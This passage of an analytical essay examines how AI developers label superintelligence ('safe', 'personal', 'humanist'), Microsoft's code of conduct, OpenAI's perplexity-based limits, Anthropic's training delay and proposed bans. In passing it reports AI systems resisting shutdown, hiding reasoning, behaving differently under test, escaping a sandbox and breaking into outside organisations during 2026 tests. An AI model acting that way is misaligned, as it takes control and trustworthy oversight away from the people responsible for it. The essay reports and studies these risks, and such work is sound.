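His points about harm don't settle the question either. Laws protecting AI might well make it harder to control, and people might well become deluded, but these would be consequences of believing that AI can suffer and have no bearing on whether it can. If some future system could suffer, these risks would be reasons to decide very carefully what to do about it. Suleyman could fairly reply that the possible harm to people is much better established than any harm to models, so a company should deal with it first.

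Microsoft also has a commercial interest here, because an owner couldn't freely sell, copy or delete an AI with rights. But that can't fully explain his view, since Anthropic also sells AI and has taken a different position.

Together, the essay and the code made "humanist" exclude more than it had in 2025. The code forbids a model to resist being shut down, and Suleyman's essay is aimed at people who might resist on its behalf. If he is right that control depends on being able to switch a system off, public sympathy for the system could be as much of an obstacle as the system's own resistance.

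Suleyman is also changing the meaning of an old word. In his November post, he praised humanism for resisting orthodoxy and totalitarian tendencies and for defending human dignity, and most of the threats he had in mind came from other people. In his argument with Anthropic, he sets humanism against machines and those who sympathise with them. He keeps the admiration that "humanist" attracts while changing what it opposes, which makes this another persuasive definition. Microsoft also uses the word in the title of *The Humanist Review*, a magazine on one of its sites. Suleyman argues openly for his use of the term, as Aberdein would want. But someone attached to the older meaning might care more about which company owns a machine than about whether it has rights.

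The new meaning also puts Suleyman at odds with Sutskever, who expects a superintelligence to be sentient. A system that considered itself sentient might count as "safe" at Sutskever's company, but Suleyman would reject it. If lawmakers wanted to permit one kind of superintelligence, they couldn't simply adopt the industry's labels, because developers disagree about which kind that should be.

### What became of the 2025 limits

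| November 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Systems always serve people | People matter more than AI, with a chain of command | Kept |
| "Subordinate, controllable AI" | Models must never resist correction or shutdown | Sharpened |
| Containment, with no method given | Models must communicate intelligibly and not hide their reasoning | Sharpened |
| "Tend towards the domain specific" | Broad reasoning and coding models alongside a healthcare model | Loosened in practice |
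| "Real restrictions on autonomy" | Rules of conduct, and a coding model built to work as an agent | Less emphasis on how much a model does alone |
| Nothing about AI consciousness | Suleyman rejects rights and welfare for models | Added |

Microsoft has made its promises about obedience more exact but has moved away from its promise to keep systems narrow. The requirements Reuters lists would apply equally to a diagnostic tool and a general superintelligence. Microsoft therefore relies less on narrowness and more on training very capable models to obey.

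The code does better than the launch post on the four tests of content. It rules out some things that could be profitable, such as an agent that finishes more jobs because it ignores restrictions. Parts of it can also be measured. Testers can try to correct or shut down a model thousands of times and count how often it resists, although a model might recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. It is harder to check whether a model is hiding its reasoning, because testers would have to compare what it writes with whatever produced its answer.

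The weakest point is who judges, since the public could comment on the draft but Microsoft decides what to change. Suleyman wants developers to disclose their models' capabilities to third parties. That would help outsiders assess the danger, but they would need other information and some authority to enforce a code of conduct.

The cost to Microsoft has probably been small so far, since the code applies to models from 2027 onwards and the company can still sell other developers' models that the code doesn't cover. AI companions may be a harder case. Suleyman wants everyone to have one, but he doesn't want it to seem conscious. A companion that appeared to miss its user would probably keep that user for longer, so Microsoft may have to accept losing customers to companies willing to sell such a companion.

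## Developers that used the bare word, avoided it or stated a limit

Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Microsoft all put a reassuring adjective before "superintelligence", so their cases can't show what a developer does without one. Other companies with similar ambitions used the word alone or chose a different word, and two of them eventually said how far they were willing to go.

### OpenAI's two vocabularies

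OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever a year before Sutskever left, used the term without an adjective and defined it as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three wanted leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by capping how fast capabilities could grow each year, and an international authority that could inspect and restrict any project above a certain threshold. They wrote that how to make a superintelligence safe was an open research question.

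Under the heading "What's not in scope", they also argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They thought the AI of 2023 was about as risky as other internet technologies, so everything OpenAI sold at the time would have been exempt. They defined what should be permitted by how capable a system was, without using an adjective such as "safe" or "humanist", which separates good systems from bad ones that may be equally capable.

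In OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence", Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever didn't think anyone should try to stop superintelligence altogether. They wrote that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", since it would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

By 2025 Altman was presenting superintelligence as OpenAI's goal. In his January blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, three weeks before Zuckerberg's memo on personal superintelligence, he described OpenAI as primarily "a superintelligence research company". "Gentle" in the title refers to the transition rather than to superintelligence itself. Altman wanted developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence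 cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. These aims cover much of what "safe" and "personal" promise, but he explained them in the text instead of adding a label to "superintelligence".

OpenAI also kept using the word in warnings. In November 2025, at about the time of Microsoft's announcement, it described the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* covered both the warning and the announcement.

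In 2026 OpenAI mostly went back to "AGI" in describing its aims. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, said the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. He used "superintelligence" once, for something that a "small handful of companies" might control, and wanted people to have "truly general AI" instead. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, promised everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which combines Meta's adjective with the older noun. OpenAI would have had little reason to put "personal" in front of "AGI" if companies needed the adjective only to soften an alarming word like "superintelligence".

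OpenAI was still avoiding the word "superintelligence" in September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled realising that he would see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* again stated the company's mission in terms of AGI and mentioned the benefits of "very intelligent machines".

For most of 2026, OpenAI tended to use "AGI" when describing what it promised and "superintelligence" when describing what it feared. A company might well do this if it thought "superintelligence" was getting a bad name. But AGI had been in OpenAI's charter since 2018, and Altman had used "superintelligence" as a boast only ten months before *Our principles*.

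### Tokyo, Hangzhou and Washington

Two Asian companies have used the bare word as a boast. On 21 June 2024, two days after Safe Superintelligence announced its founding, Masayoshi Son told shareholders of SoftBank, his Japanese investment group, that AI 10,000 times as clever as people would arrive within about ten years. He called it artificial superintelligence and said he thought he had been born to create it. A year later he said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform for it.

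Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told its cloud computing conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Alibaba's shares rose sharply that day, so investors didn't seem to object. Six weeks later, Suleyman said Microsoft would not build a system much like the one Wu had described.

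SoftBank and Alibaba are imperfect comparisons, because SoftBank mainly finances other people's models and Alibaba has more to fear from its own government than from a Western petition. Still, both men were speaking to people whose money they wanted, and neither seems to have thought the word "superintelligence" needed softening.

In September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order to rebrand AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). He also signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Zuckerberg,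 Brockman and Amodei among the executives who met Trump.

The White House has adopted the word as a compliment, so it carries little stigma, at least in Washington. The order also makes the word less precise, because a federal agency's spam filter could now count as super intelligence. Later texts are harder to interpret as well, because an American company that wrote "superintelligence" in the last months of 2026 may have been using the government's term.

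### "Powerful AI" and AGI

Amodei has avoided both "AGI" and "superintelligence". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that he disliked "AGI" because it was imprecise and had gathered science-fiction baggage and hype. He preferred "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. Such a system is a superintelligence by the looser definitions, so Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in their terminology than in what they are trying to build.

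Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, kept the term and criticized some of the people who had warned about AI in 2023 and 2024. He wrote that their language was "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and that a backlash was bound to follow. He thinks grand words make sensible people stop listening. Someone can have this concern about credibility without expecting a ban.

Other people can still apply the word "superintelligence" to a developer that avoids it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence". If superintelligence became stigmatized, critics like him would decide which developers the stigma applied to, and a milder name would do little to protect Anthropic.

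Google DeepMind has aimed at AGI since its founding in 2010, and its co-founder Shane Legg helped to popularize the term. In *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a group of its researchers explained why they found the term useful. They wanted a common scale for comparing systems, forecasting progress and matching risks to abilities. The paper grades general systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform, with levels at 50, 90 and 99 per cent. The top level, labelled "artificial superintelligence", is for systems that outperform everyone.

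This scale treats superintelligence as a level of AGI, so a company aiming at AGI can pursue superintelligence without ever announcing a new goal. The scale has a scientific purpose and seems to be a sincere proposal. It is also convenient for a company that may be building superintelligence and would like a name for it that attracts less attention.

### Superintelligence for one field

Some developers use adjectives with no moral meaning. Microsoft called its diagnostic research a step towards "medical superintelligence" months before it adopted "humanist". Lila Sciences, an American start-up that runs automated laboratories, says it is building "scientific superintelligence", and Harmonic, another start-up, is working on "mathematical superintelligence".

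Adjectives such as "mathematical" and "scientific" distinguish a system from those built for other kinds of work, and don't imply that competitors' systems are immoral. Some of these labels are also more specific than the moral ones. Harmonic's system writes proofs that a computer can check, so outsiders can judge its mathematical ability without relying on the company's claims. "Scientific" excludes much less, because science includes virology, and an AI that can plan and run biological experiments might help to make a pathogen as well as a drug.

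An adjective that names a field, such as "medical," might even be a better basis for a legal exemption than a moral adjective such as "humanist." Regulators already license medical devices and could write a rule for diagnostic systems, but they would struggle to test whether a system was humanist. If there were ever a general ban, "medical superintelligence" might be exempt, even though its owners probably chose the adjective to tell people what the product does.

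### OpenAI's limit

In December 2025, Suleyman said Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control, and he called this a novel position in the industry. On 30 November 2026, two of Microsoft's larger rivals published their own versions of this position within hours of each other.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went back to using "superintelligence" without an adjective. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to have it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they said every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

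They proposed two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in full in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

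OpenAI's reason for wanting a limit differs from the reasoning behind all three labels. It argues that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Under the labels, a developer can build a system of any strength as long as it is safe, personal or humanist. OpenAI's argument implies that such a system could still be too strong. A superintelligence that cared about all sentient life, as Sutskever hopes one will, could exceed the limit, and so could a perfectly loyal personal agent.

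The promise never to build superintelligence is weaker than it sounds, because Altman and Brockman don't say what chance of losing control would make them stop. A company deciding whether to go ahead will face some chance of losing control rather than a certainty, and its engineers may put that chance at one in a thousand while its critics put it at one in five.

Their wording follows OpenAI's earlier habit. In the post's opening paragraphs, they use "smarter AI" when they say people must continue to build it because it finds treatments and defends computers, and "superintelligence" when they call for limits.

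### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limiting how intelligent AI may become requires a way to measure intelligence. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had proposed using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen before, and lower scores are better.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its education, it repeatedly predicts the next token. To test it afterwards, researchers give it new text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

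perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a line of code continues with three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's uncertainty was on average that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

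OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be about 1.39 for the first of these models and 0.69 for the second. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small error in the score could therefore correspond to a large difference in what a model can do.

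Pachocki chose this measure because he thinks most techniques in modern AI only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict. To predict the next line of a program well, for example, a model has to work out what the program is for. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, so they can't have memorized the answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the independent evaluator METR who isn't sure it is the right metric but considers it much better than computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips, and a limit on chips wouldn't account for those gains.

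A limit on perplexity would also miss the improvements developers make after pretraining, which are now large. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity, though they came nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering, and a limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed all of that progress.

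Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same objection on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief, he noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 share a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. He also warned that a pretraining limit would lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". Rewarding results can teach an agent to break rules, so a badly placed limit could make AI less safe.

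Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company's software divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so the first company seems well ahead. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character. It is harder to correct for each company testing on its own secret code. If the companies published that code, it would soon end up in the training data. An independent evaluator could keep a secret test for all of them, but the companies would have to let it examine their unreleased models.

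More fundamentally, perplexity doesn't fit OpenAI's aim of limiting superintelligence relative to people, because it has no useful human reference point. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people do worse at this task than even fairly small and old models. By that comparison, AI overtook people years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic.

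The company's answer is to tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible basis for a limit, but the monitoring test would then mostly determine the limit, and perplexity would only determine when developers apply it. Someone would also have to guess in advance the perplexity score at which monitoring is likely to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

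### Does it amount to a limit?

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes, who writes about education and technology, calls their post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

The first principle gives him some grounds for this. If human abilities include what people can do with AI's help, each better model makes people more capable, which raises the limit for the next model. Under the principle, the limit could rise as fast as the technology improves.

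But a limit can be binding even if it may later change. Drivers must obey a speed limit, although the council may raise it after repairing the road, because the limit is a specific number and they may be fined for exceeding it. OpenAI has so far set neither a threshold nor a penalty for crossing it, and until it does, Downes is right in practice. Pachocki seems to want a specific threshold. According to the Rupture Brief, he told MIT Technology Review a week later, "We must establish a stopping point."

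OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in 2023, when it proposed an authority that could inspect systems and require audits. It has since added a measure and published its own scores, which helps its competitors, but the November 2026 post does not name an outside verifier.

OpenAI's best evidence that it would stop is that it has done so once. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause followed an AI agent's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This shows that OpenAI will stop after something goes wrong. Stopping at a threshold under the new principles would be harder, because everything might still seem to be going well and a rival might be about to overtake it.

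Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it comical that the head of one of the largest AI labs worries about the speed of AI as if nobody could do anything about it. OpenAI replies that careful labs will fall behind unless everyone accepts the same rules. The argument is reasonable, but each lab can use it to justify waiting for the others.

### Anthropic's waiting period

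Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's post. In it, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes people can build it safely. He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

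He wants a "race to the top," in which Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to copy them. He also rejected the interpretation that this means trying to finish safe AI before someone else finishes unsafe AI, which the phrase "safe superintelligence" rather suggests.

Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. On the last, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him calling for governments to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This proposal is nearly the same as OpenAI's second principle,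 but Amodei wants it in law, with testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

He made two commitments that don't depend on anyone else. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. He called this experimental and a small first step (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work.

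The 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out. If a company produced a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep that model out of research for about 8 per cent of the cycle, while the longer wait would keep it out for between a third and a half. Researchers could also keep using the previous model, so the actual slowdown would be smaller.

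Postponing the training run is a bigger sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to The Straits Times, he said the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing that many is impressive, though it also suggests that the systems had many weaknesses.

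A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the pause might be safety-washing. Anthropic could have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to spend its computing power on later stages anyway, and outsiders can't easily rule this out. Another reader replied that if the public statement were false, a whistleblower would have good reason to come forward. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, so somebody outside the company may be able to check.

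Amodei's commitments for Anthropic are small and specific, while OpenAI's are potentially enormous but don't yet include a number. Anthropic's do better on the four tests of content for now. They exclude something profitable, anyone with access can count the days, an outsider may be able to verify them, and the company visibly gives something up by waiting. But they don't limit how capable a model can be, so a company could wait 14 days after every model and still build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

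### The cases side by side

| Developer | Date | Word used | Main audience | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | superintelligence | policymakers | inspection above a threshold |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | "safe superintelligence" | recruits and investors | safety stays ahead, with no measure |
| SoftBank | June 2024 | artificial superintelligence | shareholders | none |
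| Anthropic | October 2024 | "powerful AI" | general readers | none as a condition of the term |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | superintelligence | general readers | alignment first, with no measure |
| Meta | June 2025 | "personal superintelligence" | staff, then the public | none at first; a board review of releases from 2026 |
| Alibaba | September 2025 | artificial superintelligence | customers and investors | none |
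| Microsoft | November 2025 | "humanist superintelligence" | public and recruits | restricted autonomy; a code of conduct from 2027 |
| OpenAI | April and June 2026 | AGI, "personal AGI" | public and customers | slower development "when needed" |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | superintelligence | rival labs and policymakers | evolving thresholds, with no first figure |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | "powerful AI" | lawmakers and the public | 14-day wait and a delayed training run |

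Google DeepMind's AGI and the field-specific labels don't fit neatly into the table, because they describe research programmes more than announcements.

The choice of word seems to depend partly on the audience. Executives have used the bare word to present superintelligence to investors as a prize and to policymakers as a danger. They have more often softened or replaced the word for the public and customers. *The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman wrote for the public, is an exception.

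The moral adjectives all came from a start-up or from companies trying to catch up, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic put none in front of "superintelligence". The developers that proposed the most explicit limits on the pace of AI in late 2026 also used no such label, which counts against the idea that developers naturally respond to approaching rules by adding an adjective.

These patterns rest on very few cases. Excluding SoftBank and Alibaba, six developers are building leading models or trying to, and three of them used a moral adjective. If those three had been picked at random, the chance that all of them would be outside the leading group is 1 in 20. SoftBank and Alibaba were also outside that group but used the bare word, and including them raises the chance to 10 in 56, or about 18 per cent. Counting Anthropic as a latecomer in 2024 would raise it further. The rows in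 the table also aren't independent. Altman signed all five of the OpenAI texts, so about a third of the rows may reflect changes in one man's choice of words.

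## How opponents define what should be forbidden

The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in November 2026 would still let them build very powerful systems. People who want superintelligence forbidden have proposed their own limits since 2023, but they don't all agree on what those limits should be. A label that helps a company avoid one proposed ban may not help it avoid another.

### From a pause to a prohibition

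The first organised objections didn't call for a ban on superintelligence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading lab stopped. That May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Sutskever signed it, but the statement didn't forbid anything, so signing didn't require them to give anything up.

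On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that developers could do the work "safely and controllably" and the project had "strong public buy-in". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was a call for a global ban, not for another temporary pause.

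The signatories were an unusual mixture. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. By the time of its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. According to a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a poll released with the statement found that 64 per cent of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, while 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

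In March 2026 a coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the conditional prohibition almost word for word. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presents the declaration as a set of goals for a new movement. In September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In November critics attacked Anthropic's claim to be safe.

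| Date | Objection | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter for a six-month pause | |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on the risk of extinction | |
| 19 June 2024 | | "safe" |
| 30 June 2025 | | "personal" |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | |
| 6 November 2025 | | "humanist" |
| 4 March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | |
| 23 September 2026 | Bill to ban superintelligence | |
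| 18 November 2026 | Statement against Anthropic | |

"Safe" came 16 months before the Statement on Superintelligence and "personal" nearly four months before it. "Humanist" followed it by 15 days.

### A ban that could end

The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence asked for a ban that would end once both conditions are met, so they too have defined a permitted version. They describe it in the developers' vocabulary. Sutskever's company promises a "safe" superintelligence and Suleyman a "controllable" one, while the signatories want it done "safely and controllably".

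The developers' commitments differ from the statement in who decides, and when. Safe Superintelligence judges for itself, while it builds, whether safety is ahead of capabilities. Microsoft wrote the code of conduct for its own models and will decide how to revise it. Under the statement, scientists at large would have to be convinced, and the public would have to agree, before anyone started.

The label "safe" doesn't address the condition about public support. People might accept that a superintelligence would be perfectly safe and still not want one, perhaps because they want to keep their jobs, and in that case the ban would stay. "Humanist" comes a little closer, since Suleyman wrote in his launch essay that it was time to consider what boundaries people want, though he didn't offer to wait for their answer.

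The statement does well on three of the four tests of content. Its conditions would exclude something very profitable, leave the judgement to people other than developers and cost developers a great deal, but they are hard to measure. The signatories don't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or which fields they should come from, and "buy-in" could mean anything from a good poll to a referendum. The Center for AI Safety reports a similar objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who complained that the statement lacked details on how to carry out a moratorium. It also reports the reply by the blogger Scott Alexander and others that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a petition, but a statute would need more exact conditions.

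It is also unclear how scientists could reach a consensus on a machine that nobody may build. Sutskever has come to think that people can't prepare for powerful AI until they have seen it. If he is right, the ban would prevent the experience that might justify lifting it. The signatories could answer that researchers can learn from weaker systems, and that engineers review a reactor's design before building it. The strength of that answer depends largely on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. If they don't, a conditional ban would be close to permanent. But a developer's assurances would then be worth little too, because the developer would also be extrapolating from weaker systems.

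### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre had already proposed a more technical boundary in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay of March 2025. He argues that the danger lies in combining three properties:

- autonomy, the ability to act without step-by-step supervision
- generality, competence across many kinds of task
- intelligence, a high level of skill at those tasks

Many useful systems have only one or two of the three properties. A chess program is extremely skilled, but only at chess. A self-driving car acts alone, but only on roads. A chatbot can answer questions on any subject and still do nothing until somebody asks one. Aguirre wants developers to keep building tools like these, but not systems in which all three properties are strong.

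The combination matters because each property makes the others more dangerous. A general system may have many ways around an obstacle set by its operators. If it is also autonomous, it can try one without approval, and if it is highly intelligent, it will probably succeed. Removing any one of the three properties makes the system much easier to control, so developers have some choice about which one to give up.

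Microsoft's 2025 definition, read strictly, does well by this standard. Suleyman accepted very high intelligence but wanted focused systems with limited autonomy, and both limits would keep a humanist system out of the dangerous region. The Statement on Superintelligence might not apply to such a system either. A preamble on the statement's website describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which a diagnostic system does not do.

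On the looser reading, which fits Microsoft's 2026 models better, only limited autonomy keeps a system out of Aguirre's dangerous region once it handles software, mathematics and general reasoning. Microsoft's code of conduct concentrates on obedience, for example by requiring models to accept shutdown. But a highly capable, general system that works unsupervised falls within that region however well its developer has trained it to obey.

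Suleyman's own position on a ban is less clear. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists him among more than 900 individual signatories but doesn't date his signature. Several of its principles match his published views, such as those against legal personhood for AI and against systems that resist shutdown. But the declaration would also prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports it. Someone who accepts that while working towards "humanist superintelligence" must either intend to wait or believe that the declaration doesn't prohibit the humanist kind. The second explanation fits better with Microsoft's steady release of models. If so, Microsoft is using "superintelligence" for something that campaigners would call a tool.

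Aguirre's three properties all come in degrees, and autonomy is easy to add later. A programmer can add it to a model that only answers questions by writing a short program that feeds the model's answers back to it as new instructions. A company could therefore sell a model with two of the properties and leave its customers to add the third. Partly for this reason, Aguirre also proposes limiting computing power to 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Inspectors could measure both, much as OpenAI could measure the computing power that its old contract allowed Microsoft. The limits would have to be lowered as methods improved.

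The declaration instead identifies the systems it would forbid by their design features. Under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", it lists systems that can replicate themselves, autonomously improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The ban would cover the self-improving systems that Zuckerberg is prepared to accept as long as people keep the balance of power, even if Meta calls its other products "personal".

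### The bill in Congress

The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 sets no conditions for lifting its ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That would include AGI, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not avoid the ban by having chosen the milder term. The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so developers could not avoid the ban by leaving customers to add autonomy. Read literally, it might cover some models already on sale, depending on how many domains make a "broad range".

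The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developing or deploying either kind would be illegal, and a new federal department would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

In public, the sponsors describe the forbidden class differently from the definition in the summary. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes him as wanting to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar as wanting to ban those "too powerful to control". Under that description, a developer who could prove that its superintelligence was controllable would be allowed to build it. The definition in the summary would still forbid it, because the first part of that definition depends on ability alone. A company that wanted its "safe"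 or "humanist" system exempted could therefore seek an amendment that uses the sponsors' public wording.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The last of these could apply to Safe Superintelligence's first model, which was rumoured to learn by changing its own weights. A system can have all of these characteristics while being far from superintelligent, so the ban's threshold is much closer to existing technology than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

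Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. A "medical superintelligence" that could do nothing outside medicine might therefore be legal, provided nobody could easily extend it to other fields.

The bill, in which two members of Congress propose 20-year sentences for building superintelligence, has little chance of passing soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. Some sympathetic campaigners have held back, including Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors to Roll Call but wanted "a more measured approach". President Trump wanted the country to build superintelligence first, and told the United Nations in the same week that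 "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

### Critics who accept no adjective

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think every current promise of a safe superintelligence is false. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, without understanding what the numbers do, rather than designing it as engineers design a bridge. The system may end up with drives that produced good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour when it has more power. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly misdirected drives would pursue them with abilities nobody could match, and that its makers would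 have no second attempt.

On this view, companies don't know how to make what the adjectives describe. "Personal" is no better than "safe", because nobody, including the user, could direct the system. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban that would make it illegal to run more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. That threshold is far below what any leading lab uses, and a company couldn't avoid the ban by arguing about what its system is for.

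The comparison with evolution is open to dispute, because developers can examine a model, test it and retrain it if it goes wrong, and nothing in evolution did this for human brains. But the methods for examining models are still crude, and models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026 despite their developers' efforts to train them well. Even a reader who doubts that disaster is nearly certain can conclude that no developer has justified using the label "safe".

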